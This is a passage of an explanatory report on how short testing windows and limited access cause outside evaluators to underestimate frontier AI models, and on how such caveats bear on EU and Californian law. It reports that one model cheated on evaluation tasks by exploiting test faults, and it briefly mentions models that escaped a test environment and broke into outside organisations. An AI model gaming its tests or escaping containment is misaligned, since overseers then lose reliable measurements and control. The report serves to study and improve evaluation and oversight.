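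Suppose an evaluator has access to a model for ten business days, or 12 calendar days, from a Monday to the Friday of the following week. It spends the first two days on setup and the last two on its report, which leaves eight days for testing because the software can run over the weekend. It has 170 tasks, the number METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and wants six attempts at each, with an average of 5 million tokens per attempt. The developer limits the evaluator to 1 million tokens a minute. All the figures except the 170 tasks are invented.

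One full run needs 170 × 6 × 5 million tokens, or 5.1 billion. The connection can carry 1.44 billion tokens a day, so a run takes about three and a half days. The evaluator can finish two runs in eight days, which is enough to run the tests, fix whatever went wrong and run them again.

If two other testers share the connection equally, the evaluator's allowance falls to 0.48 billion tokens a day, and one run would take almost 11 days. After eight days, the run would be about three-quarters finished. The evaluator could cut the attempts from six to four per task and finish in just over seven days, but it would have no time to repair and repeat anything. It would still truthfully report the window as ten business days.

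The result depends heavily on the average length of an attempt, which outsiders rarely know. At 1 million tokens per attempt instead of 5 million, even the evaluator with a third of the connection could complete three full runs. A cap may matter less when the evaluator runs only a handful of tasks, as METR did with Opus 5.5. A higher cap would not speed up a single long attempt much, because the model has to finish each step before it starts the next.

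An evaluator may run out of money before the cap applies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but uses access and tokens that companies provide. Franzen reports standard prices for Mythos 5.2 of $8 per million uncached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the full run in the example would cost about $73,000 if four-fifths of the tokens were input. Discounts for repeated input could lower the bill considerably. But if the developer had granted a $50,000 credit and the evaluator had no other funds, the first run would have stopped early at standard prices, however many days remained.

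Staff time can be the tightest limit. Six attempts at each of 170 tasks produce 1,020 transcripts. If half the attempts fail and a person needs 15 minutes to work out why each one failed, reviewing the failures takes about 128 hours, or 16 eight-hour days. Two people have 12 working days between them in the middle of this window, so they could review about three-quarters of the failures from one run. They could use an AI model to sort the transcripts first, but they would have to check its work.

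### Records to request

Public sources can supply most of the dates but few of the other numbers. An investigator with the power to demand documents, or an evaluator willing to share them, can provide the rest.

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement and messages about dates | Both | When results were due, who set the date, and whether the evaluator asked for more time |
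| API logs for the evaluator's account | Developer | First and last use, tokens per day, and requests blocked by the cap |
| Rate limits, token credits and other accounts on the connection | Developer | How much of the capacity the evaluator could really use |
| Identifier and delivery date of each checkpoint, with later changes | Developer | Which version the evaluator tested and how it differed from the release |
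| Settings on the evaluator's access | Developer | Whether safeguards were on, whether the reasoning was complete, and whether further training was possible |
| Access given to the developer's own testers | Developer | Whether it could have offered the evaluator more |
| Timesheets or a staff list | Evaluator | How many person-days went into elicitation, checking and writing |
| Run logs and notes on unresolved failures | Evaluator | Which runs finished and what work remained |
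| First results sent to the developer, with the date | Both | What the developer knew before release |
| Launch plans and their revisions | Developer | Whether the release date moved, and whether testing could have moved with it |

The API logs are the best place to start. Computers create them automatically, before anyone has a reason to argue over how long the test lasted, and the first and last timestamps would probably explain the conflict over o3. The logs don't record whether anyone was reading the results, so the evaluator's timesheets and notes matter too. A company may delete old logs on a fixed schedule, so an investigator should ask it to preserve them before negotiating over other records.

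## Estimating how much ability a short test misses

A short test underestimates a model only if more effort would have raised its score. Researchers can check this by retesting the same model on the same tasks with more effort, and UK AISI did so on a large scale in 2026. The extra effort raised scores a lot on some tasks and made almost no difference on others.

### METR's test of o1-preview in 2024

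In September 2024 METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer, on one set of tasks measuring autonomy (how well a model works without human help) and another measuring AI research and development. Neither model beat the best public model METR had tested. METR still set no upper bound on their abilities, because performance had risen substantially after only a small amount of work on the scaffold, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and it judged the models' reasoning and planning to be strong.

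The score gains from METR's changes to the scaffold are better evidence of missed ability than the length of the test, which was six days for o1-preview. If those changes had barely affected the scores, six days might have been enough.

It is harder to say how many of the failures METR could have fixed. In online discussion of METR's work on the o1 models, one reader started from a figure of 70% spurious failures and expected a large improvement once METR removed even some of them. A METR staff member replied that METR defined "spurious" broadly. In experiments with earlier models, only about half of such problems had been fixable with a little effort. At that rate, about 35 of every 100 failures would have been easy to fix. The score would have risen by less than that, because a model can still fail a task after someone fixes the tool it was using.

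METR did not estimate how far the scores would have gone. An estimate needs a comparison in which only the effort changes.

### Raising the computing budget

Tokens are the easiest kind of effort to vary. In March 2026 UK AISI and the security company Irregular published a comparison on hacking tasks. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran part of its private test set on older models and on models from November 2025, with much larger token budgets than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its software summarised the earlier steps of long attempts so that the model could keep track of them.

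The models needed a budget of more than 10 million tokens, and up to 50 million, to solve about 8% of UK AISI's tasks. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. UK AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that other fields might not show the same pattern.

The extra tokens were not very expensive: an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost $10 on average and always less than $60. In a later study, UK AISI used a hacking suite of 71 tasks. Five attempts at each task in a suite that size would cost about $3,550 at the average price. Newer models may cost more, but an evaluator who gives cost as the reason for a small token budget should be able to show the calculation.

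McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied the same question beyond hacking. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models ten attempts at each task in five public benchmarks, with large token budgets and many chances to submit an answer. In half the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased beyond what published tests typically use. Where published budgets vary, the comparison starts from the largest.

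| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
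| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. The small gains on software also need careful interpretation, because the typical budgets were already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An evaluator would have missed much of the models' ability by stopping at 1 million tokens, but little by stopping at 7 million.

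A small token budget lowers scores most on long tasks, which are often the ones that matter for a danger threshold. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, UK AISI compared the fewest tokens any model used to succeed with the time the task takes a skilled human. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

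A larger token budget can greatly increase a model's measured time horizon. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the best recent models complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

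Some of these gains depend on conditions that some real users would not have. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it was not. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so a test with feedback is realistic for hacking. Someone asking for expert advice often has no way to check it, so the smaller gain is a better guide for that use.

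### When more effort changed little

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The cause may be the test rather than the models. McFadyen and colleagues note that the automatic grader may have reached its limit, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the main version of HealthBench as approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models.

In its 2025 test of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR allowed 8 million tokens per attempt for two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and 2 million for the other models. Based on a preliminary analysis, it expected that only Qwen2.5-72B might benefit substantially from a larger budget. METR had struggled to run that model for longer because its API was unreliable. METR also cautioned in the same report that other scaffolds might bring out much more ability, so a test can give models enough tokens and still miss what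 they could do with a better scaffold.

If extra tokens barely raise a model's score, that doesn't prove the test captured its full ability. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, and they warn that a different one might still raise scores on benchmarks where extra tokens did little. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that most audits ignore how attackers can keep improving a hacking agent. Attackers have a financial motive to do so, and they can check whether each change helped.

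The effects of better scaffolds and further training are harder to study than the effects of more tokens, because researchers can't increase a programmer's ingenuity by a set amount and measure the result. A new scaffold can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much lower time horizon in OpenAI's own scaffold than in METR's, though the two sets of tasks were only roughly comparable. An evaluator who lacked time to try a second scaffold can't assume it would have raised the score.

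### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a much larger uncertainty, mainly because the model cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. The estimate depends on how METR handles those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
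|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts at the same tasks. Discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limit, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

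None of the three treatments measures what the model could have done honestly, because an attempt in which it cheated doesn't show whether it would have solved the task without cheating. Counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate the time horizon, and counting them all as successes very probably overestimates it.

More testing time would have solved only part of this problem. Further attempts at the same tasks would have narrowed each confidence interval, but METR would still have had to decide how to treat cheating. With enough time, it could also have closed the loopholes, reworded the instructions and run the tasks again. This might well have helped, since METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats. But the estimates above 270 hours are far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and it would need new, longer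 tasks to measure ability at that level.

METR rejected the "270 hours" figure, so a lawyer would be wrong to quote it as METR's finding. METR instead based its conclusion about risk on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.

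### How precise a time horizon is

Even when a model doesn't cheat, its time horizon is a rough measurement. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) stated that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were wider for recent models, and that it was unclear whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5. If an evaluator thinks another week would have raised a time horizon by 30%, that gain is smaller than the uncertainty in the published number.

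Part of the uncertainty arises because the measure relies on how long tasks take people, and those times can be wrong. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated speed of progress barely changed, so the trend across models is more reliable than the figure for any one model.

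The same multiple can also represent different gains in ability, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but for longer tasks, difficulty rose steadily with the time people needed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A court can learn little from an expert's statement that a test "missed a factor of three" unless the expert also gives the starting point.

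Longer tasks would help, since most of the tasks behind METR's original calculation took people 8 hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). METR has since added some longer ones. But in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

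Press accounts of the update give some of the reasons. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. METR also added only a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). People have to score work like this, so a larger token budget cannot make up for a shortage of staff.

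The tests also go out of date quickly. Faisal puts the latest time horizons at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, tasks four times as long as today's best model can handle would be too short in a little over seven months. An evaluator may then be unable to set an upper bound on a model's ability, however much time the developer allows.

Test scores can also overstate how useful a model is in practice. Faisal describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that, on real work, models could do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. So even if a test score was too low, the model may not be able to do more in the real world than the score suggested.

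### Why a later score may differ

When a model scores higher some months after its release, the first test may have been too short, but the later test may also differ from it in several other ways.

**The model may have changed.** UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier one completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower". The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. UK AISI attributes the improvement to the checkpoint, so it does not show what more time with the earlier one would have revealed.

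**Chance may explain part of the difference.** If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes in ten attempts would still occur about a quarter of the time. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement, since no model had done it before.

**The tasks may have changed.** In January 2026 METR switched to a new version of its task set and recalculated the time horizons of older models. GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR (2026) thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Someone who saw only GPT-5's old and new time horizons might think that METR had under-elicited it the first time.

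**The scoring may have changed.** OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for the length of the answers, which alone lowers GPT-5.1's score from 64.2 to 50.9. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots, which may score slightly differently from the versions in earlier system cards.

A later test is good evidence of under-elicitation only if the checkpoint, tasks and scoring stayed the same and the effort increased. Even then, the extra effort may have relied on a technique that nobody knew at the time of the first test.

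### Plotting score against effort

An analyst with the evaluator's logs can estimate the missed ability without waiting for a later test. The analyst plots score against effort, checks whether the score was still rising when access ended, and gives the estimate as a range.

The horizontal axis should measure the kind of effort that the caveat mentions. For tokens, one set of runs is enough, because the logs show how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded at each task. From these counts, the analyst can calculate what the score would have been with a smaller budget. System cards may also help. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows performance at several levels of reasoning effort.

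Suppose an evaluator gives two models 100 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Tokens per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 30% | 43% |
| 2.5 million | 37% | 47% |
| 5 million | 43% | 48% |
| 10 million | 48% | 48.2% |

The final scores are almost identical, but Model A was still improving. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope at the end of the curve:

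slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The resulting slope is the number of percentage points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. They call the remaining growth weak when the slope is below 1. Model A's slope is 5 ÷ 0.301, or about 16.6. Model B's is 0.2 ÷ 0.301, or about 0.7. Model B gained only one success in 500 attempts from the last doubling, which could easily be luck.

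Next the analyst has to decide how much effort the test should have allowed, for instance as much as a well-motivated attacker could put in. Suppose that is 50 million tokens, five times the limit. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7, so at a constant slope Model A would gain another 11.6 points and reach about 60%. If it stopped improving, it would stay at 48%. Its last three doublings gained 7, 6 and 5 points, and if the gains kept shrinking by a point each time, it would reach about 56%. The analyst can report a range of 48% to 60% for Model A at 50 million tokens. For Model B the range is only 48.2% to 48.7%.

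If the danger threshold were 55%, the test would support a claim that Model B is below it, at least with this scaffold. It would not support the same claim about Model A, even though Model A's published score is slightly lower.

The true value could be above the top of the range. The curve could steepen if several tasks need at least 30 million tokens, and a better scaffold could raise the whole curve. The estimate also becomes less reliable the further the analyst extends the line beyond the tested budgets. UK AISI still treats it as an open question whether runs with small token budgets can predict the results of runs with large ones.

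The choice of tasks adds a separate uncertainty of up to about 5 points in either direction for a set of 100 tasks. It affects the gap between scores at two budgets much less, because the model attempted the same tasks at both.

If the evaluator ran out of time to repair its setup, the analyst needs a different calculation, because scores don't rise smoothly as the setup is repaired. One broken tool may account for a dozen failures. This calculation relies on the evaluator's notes on the remaining failures. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each, passes 48, and fails 20 of the other 52 for spurious reasons. If half of those 20 are easy to fix, and the model then passes them at its usual rate of 48%, its score rises to about 53%. If the evaluator could fix all 20 and the model passed every one, its score would be 68%. The range is therefore 48% to 68%, with 53% as a sensible middle estimate.

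A test can have both too small a token budget and problems that were never fixed. The analyst shouldn't just add the estimated gains from more tokens and from repairs. If a model fails a task after using up its tokens on a broken tool, both estimates may include that task, and adding them would count it twice.

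## Matching the caveat to a legal duty

An estimate that a test missed up to 12 percentage points of a model's ability is a finding about the model. To use it against the developer, a lawyer must identify a legal duty and show how the caveat helps prove that the developer breached it. The duty might be to test well, to give outside evaluators enough time and access, or only to be honest about whatever testing took place. The EU's rules cover all three. The American state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety practices and follow them.

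### The EU's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55(1) gives the providers of these models (the Act's term for the companies that put them on the market) four duties:

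- (a) to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses and documenting the results;
- (b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- (c) to track, document and report serious incidents;
- (d) to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A caveat about a short test has no bearing on the last two duties. It may help prove a breach of the first if it identifies something a state-of-the-art evaluation would have included. For example, UK AISI and Irregular showed in March 2026 that some hacking tasks need more than 10 million tokens. A provider whose hacking tests of a later model stopped at 1 million would find it hard to call them state of the art. If an outside evaluator had complained about the same limit, its caveat would show that a competent tester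 saw the problem at the time. The lawyer would still have to show that the provider's own tests had the same gap.

A caveat can help prove a breach of duty (b) when the provider relied on the evaluator's test. Suppose a provider concludes that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack and gives an outside test as its main reason. If the evaluator wrote that it could not set an upper bound on the model's ability, the provider's conclusion lacks support. If the provider had other good evidence, the caveat would weaken that conclusion much less.

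Article 55 does not mention elicitation, outside evaluators or the time they need. A recital in the Act's preamble, which explains the law but creates no duty by itself, refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an October 2026 report on a workshop, goes further. It describes outside evaluators as a key element in assessing and mitigating systemic risk, citing Article 55(1)(b) as the basis, and proposes to score them on their qualifications and independence. But the Commission presents these as the current views of its AI Office, which may change, and a court would begin with the wording of the Article.

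### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains in detail how a provider can meet Article 55. Independent experts drafted the code and published it in July 2025. Companies that sign it are called signatories.

One appendix deals directly with under-elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what likely misusers could do and how the provider expects people to use the model. They include adjusting the computing budget, rate limits, scaffold and tools, and training the model further. For signatories, this answers the earlier question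 of how much effort is "reasonable". A provider can't defend a weak scaffold by pointing out that most customers use nothing better if a criminal group could easily build a better one.

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need an external evaluator if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed. Signatories must give their evaluators adequate access. Depending on the test, this can include the model's internal states, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

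The Code describes 20 business days as an appropriate time for most systemic risks. METR had ten each with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The shortfall is easy to prove from dates alone, but it is not automatically a breach. The word "most" allows for a risk, or a method of testing it, that needs less time. Anthropic could argue that METR relied mainly on company data when it assessed Mythos 5.1, and that reading benchmark results takes less time than building new tests. A provider could also show that another evaluator had tested for the same risk for longer. In practice, a provider that gives an evaluator less than 20 business days has to explain why the shorter window was enough.

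Different caveats match different parts of the Code. An evaluator's remark that it used simple scaffolds is relevant to elicitation, and a remark that it had only a week is relevant to time. A complaint that the model kept refusing dangerous tasks suggests that the evaluator did not get the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluator wrote only that its findings were "preliminary", a lawyer can't tell which part of the Code the provider may have breached.

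Before releasing a model, signatories must also send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, this Model Report covers external evaluations and must be updated as risks change. An evaluator's caveat therefore helps the AI Office check the report. If the provider called an outside test thorough but the evaluator described it as a week's work on an earlier checkpoint, the Office can ask about that discrepancy.

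### Signatories and everyone else

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European standard replaces it. A signatory that ignores the elicitation appendix therefore loses its easiest way of showing that it met Article 55. Because the Code is not law, the Commission still has to establish a breach of the Act, and the signatory could argue that it met the same duty in another way.

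Companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have the same duties under the Act. Under Article 55(2), a provider in Meta's position must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the provider compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. Although a lawyer can't accuse such a company of breaking a promise to allow 20 business days, they can cite the figure as evidence of what experts considered adequate and ask what the company did instead.

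Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, similarly writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A caveat about time or access is therefore worth raising against a provider whether or not it has signed, although the argument is shorter if it has.

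### Which releases the Act can reach

Much of the best-known evidence comes from models that were on the market before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Article 111 gives providers until August 2, 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on August 2, 2026.

| Release in the EU | Legal position | Models with a documented testing window |
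|---|---|---|
| Before August 2, 2025 | The provider has until August 2, 2027 to comply | o1-preview, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini |
| August 2, 2025 to August 1, 2026 | The duties applied at release, but the Commission could not yet enforce them | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5 |
| From August 2, 2026 | The duties and the enforcement powers both apply | Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 |

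METR's warning about o3 is therefore no basis for alleging a breach of Article 55 today, but it is useful background because it shows what OpenAI knew by April 2025 about the limits of short tests.

The middle group is harder because no court has decided whether the Commission may fine a provider for testing that ended before its powers began. The Commission would have a stronger case if the provider kept offering the model after August 2, 2026 without fixing a risk assessment it knew was weak, because the Commission could then argue that the breach was continuing.

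Time limits are unlikely to be a problem for recent models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it stops. A request for information or for access to the model restarts the five-year period. The Commission must normally finish within ten years, although time spent in court extends that limit.

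The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release. This exemption should not protect a provider that released a model after a poor evaluation, because Article 55 applies once the model is on the market. It could matter for a model the provider uses only internally. A lawyer relying on an evaluator's complaint about access to such a model first has to show that the Act applies.

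### The Commission's powers and fines

Suppose the AI Office reads a caveat and suspects a breach. Articles 91 to 93 give it a sequence of powers:

1. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk.
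3. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A private evaluator's caveat can prompt the first two steps but can't replace them. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If METR wrote that it could not rule out a dangerous ability, the Commission would have a reason to run its own test, but it would need the results before it could request the measures.

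The Commission can insist on much better access than METR usually gets. Its implementing regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the regulation, the Commission can specify the connection's speed and capacity. It can also ask for the model's weights, the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must keep the access free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

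Those rules would have solved several of the problems that private evaluators describe, such as a shared connection with a low cap. But providers owe this access only to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a developer that gives METR a slow connection doesn't breach the regulation. A lawyer can cite the regulation only by analogy, as a sign of what the Commission thinks a proper evaluation needs.

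Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaching the Act's duties, for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, for failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, or for refusing access to the model.

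In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so the timing of a caveat can matter more than its wording. A provider that received the caveat before release knew that the test was limited. If it released the model without addressing the limits, the Commission could argue that it was negligent. A caveat that the evaluator first raised a month after release doesn't support that argument.

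In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order temporary measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission needs evidence of a risk of serious damage and a prima facie case that the provider broke the Act. An evaluator's inability to set an upper bound on the model's capabilities could support the claim of risk, but the Commission would need other evidence of the breach.

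Whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers is less certain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030. Pour Demain also signed an open letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about evaluation results. Until it can do this routinely, evaluators' public caveats will be among the few independent signs of which claims to check.

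### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler. The Commission announced on September 1 that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Accounts of what the Commission asked also differ. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, describes requests to more than 30 companies without separating the topics. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, links that number to questions about copyright. Virkkunen said that only some developers of the most advanced models, which she did not name, had received the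 safety questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. A request to a company therefore doesn't show that the Commission asked it about evaluators.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was using its safety questions to find out how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. In October, Virkkunen described the requests as covering "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

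A caveat is particularly useful for checking a developer's answers to the AI Office. Suppose a developer says that its evaluator had ample time and all the access it wanted, but the evaluator reported that it had only a week and that the model refused dangerous tasks. The Office could investigate whether the developer gave it incorrect or misleading information. Under Article 101, giving such information is itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission would not have to prove that the test missed any ability.

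Since then, the Commission has focused on two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment and safety practices afterwards. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

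As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents don't mention short testing windows. If the Commission brings a case, the case may clarify what Article 55 requires of a risk assessment, but it probably won't settle how much an evaluator's caveat proves.

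### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model materially contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage.

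Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, assesses whether a model has reached them, and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The law does not set a standard for elicitation, require outside evaluators or give them a minimum amount of time.

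Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. What a caveat can prove therefore depends heavily on what the developer has promised. Suppose an evaluator reports that it had one week with an early checkpoint, and compare two invented commitments:

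- The first developer's framework promises at least one outside evaluator three weeks with the final checkpoint before every major release. If no other evaluator got this, the caveat is strong evidence that the developer broke its own framework.
- The second developer's framework states that the company may consult outside experts where it considers this useful. The same caveat proves no breach of that commitment, though the test was just as short.

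This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Ziosi and colleagues write that one choice California still faces in carrying out the law is how detailed the frameworks should be. If the state accepts vague frameworks, evaluators' caveats will rarely prove that a developer violated its own.

The disclosure duties apply even to a developer with a vague framework. An evaluator's account of its time and access is direct evidence of the "extent" to which it took part. If the developer wrote only that a well-known evaluator had tested the model, a prosecutor could argue that the developer had disclosed the evaluator's involvement but not its extent. The developer could reply that it had linked to the evaluator's full report and that the law asks for a summary.

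SB 53 also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. If a developer announced "independent testing confirmed that our model cannot assist a serious cyberattack", but the evaluator had told it that the test could not support an upper bound on the model's capabilities, the caveat would show that the announcement was misleading. If the evaluator sent the caveat before the announcement, it would also show that the developer had reason to know the announcement was misleading.

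The law protects statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An omission is also harder to challenge than a false claim. OpenAI's summary of METR's work on o3, which left out METR's view that more effort could raise the scores, predates SB 53. A similar omission today would support a case mainly if the rest of the developer's text implied that the test had been thorough.

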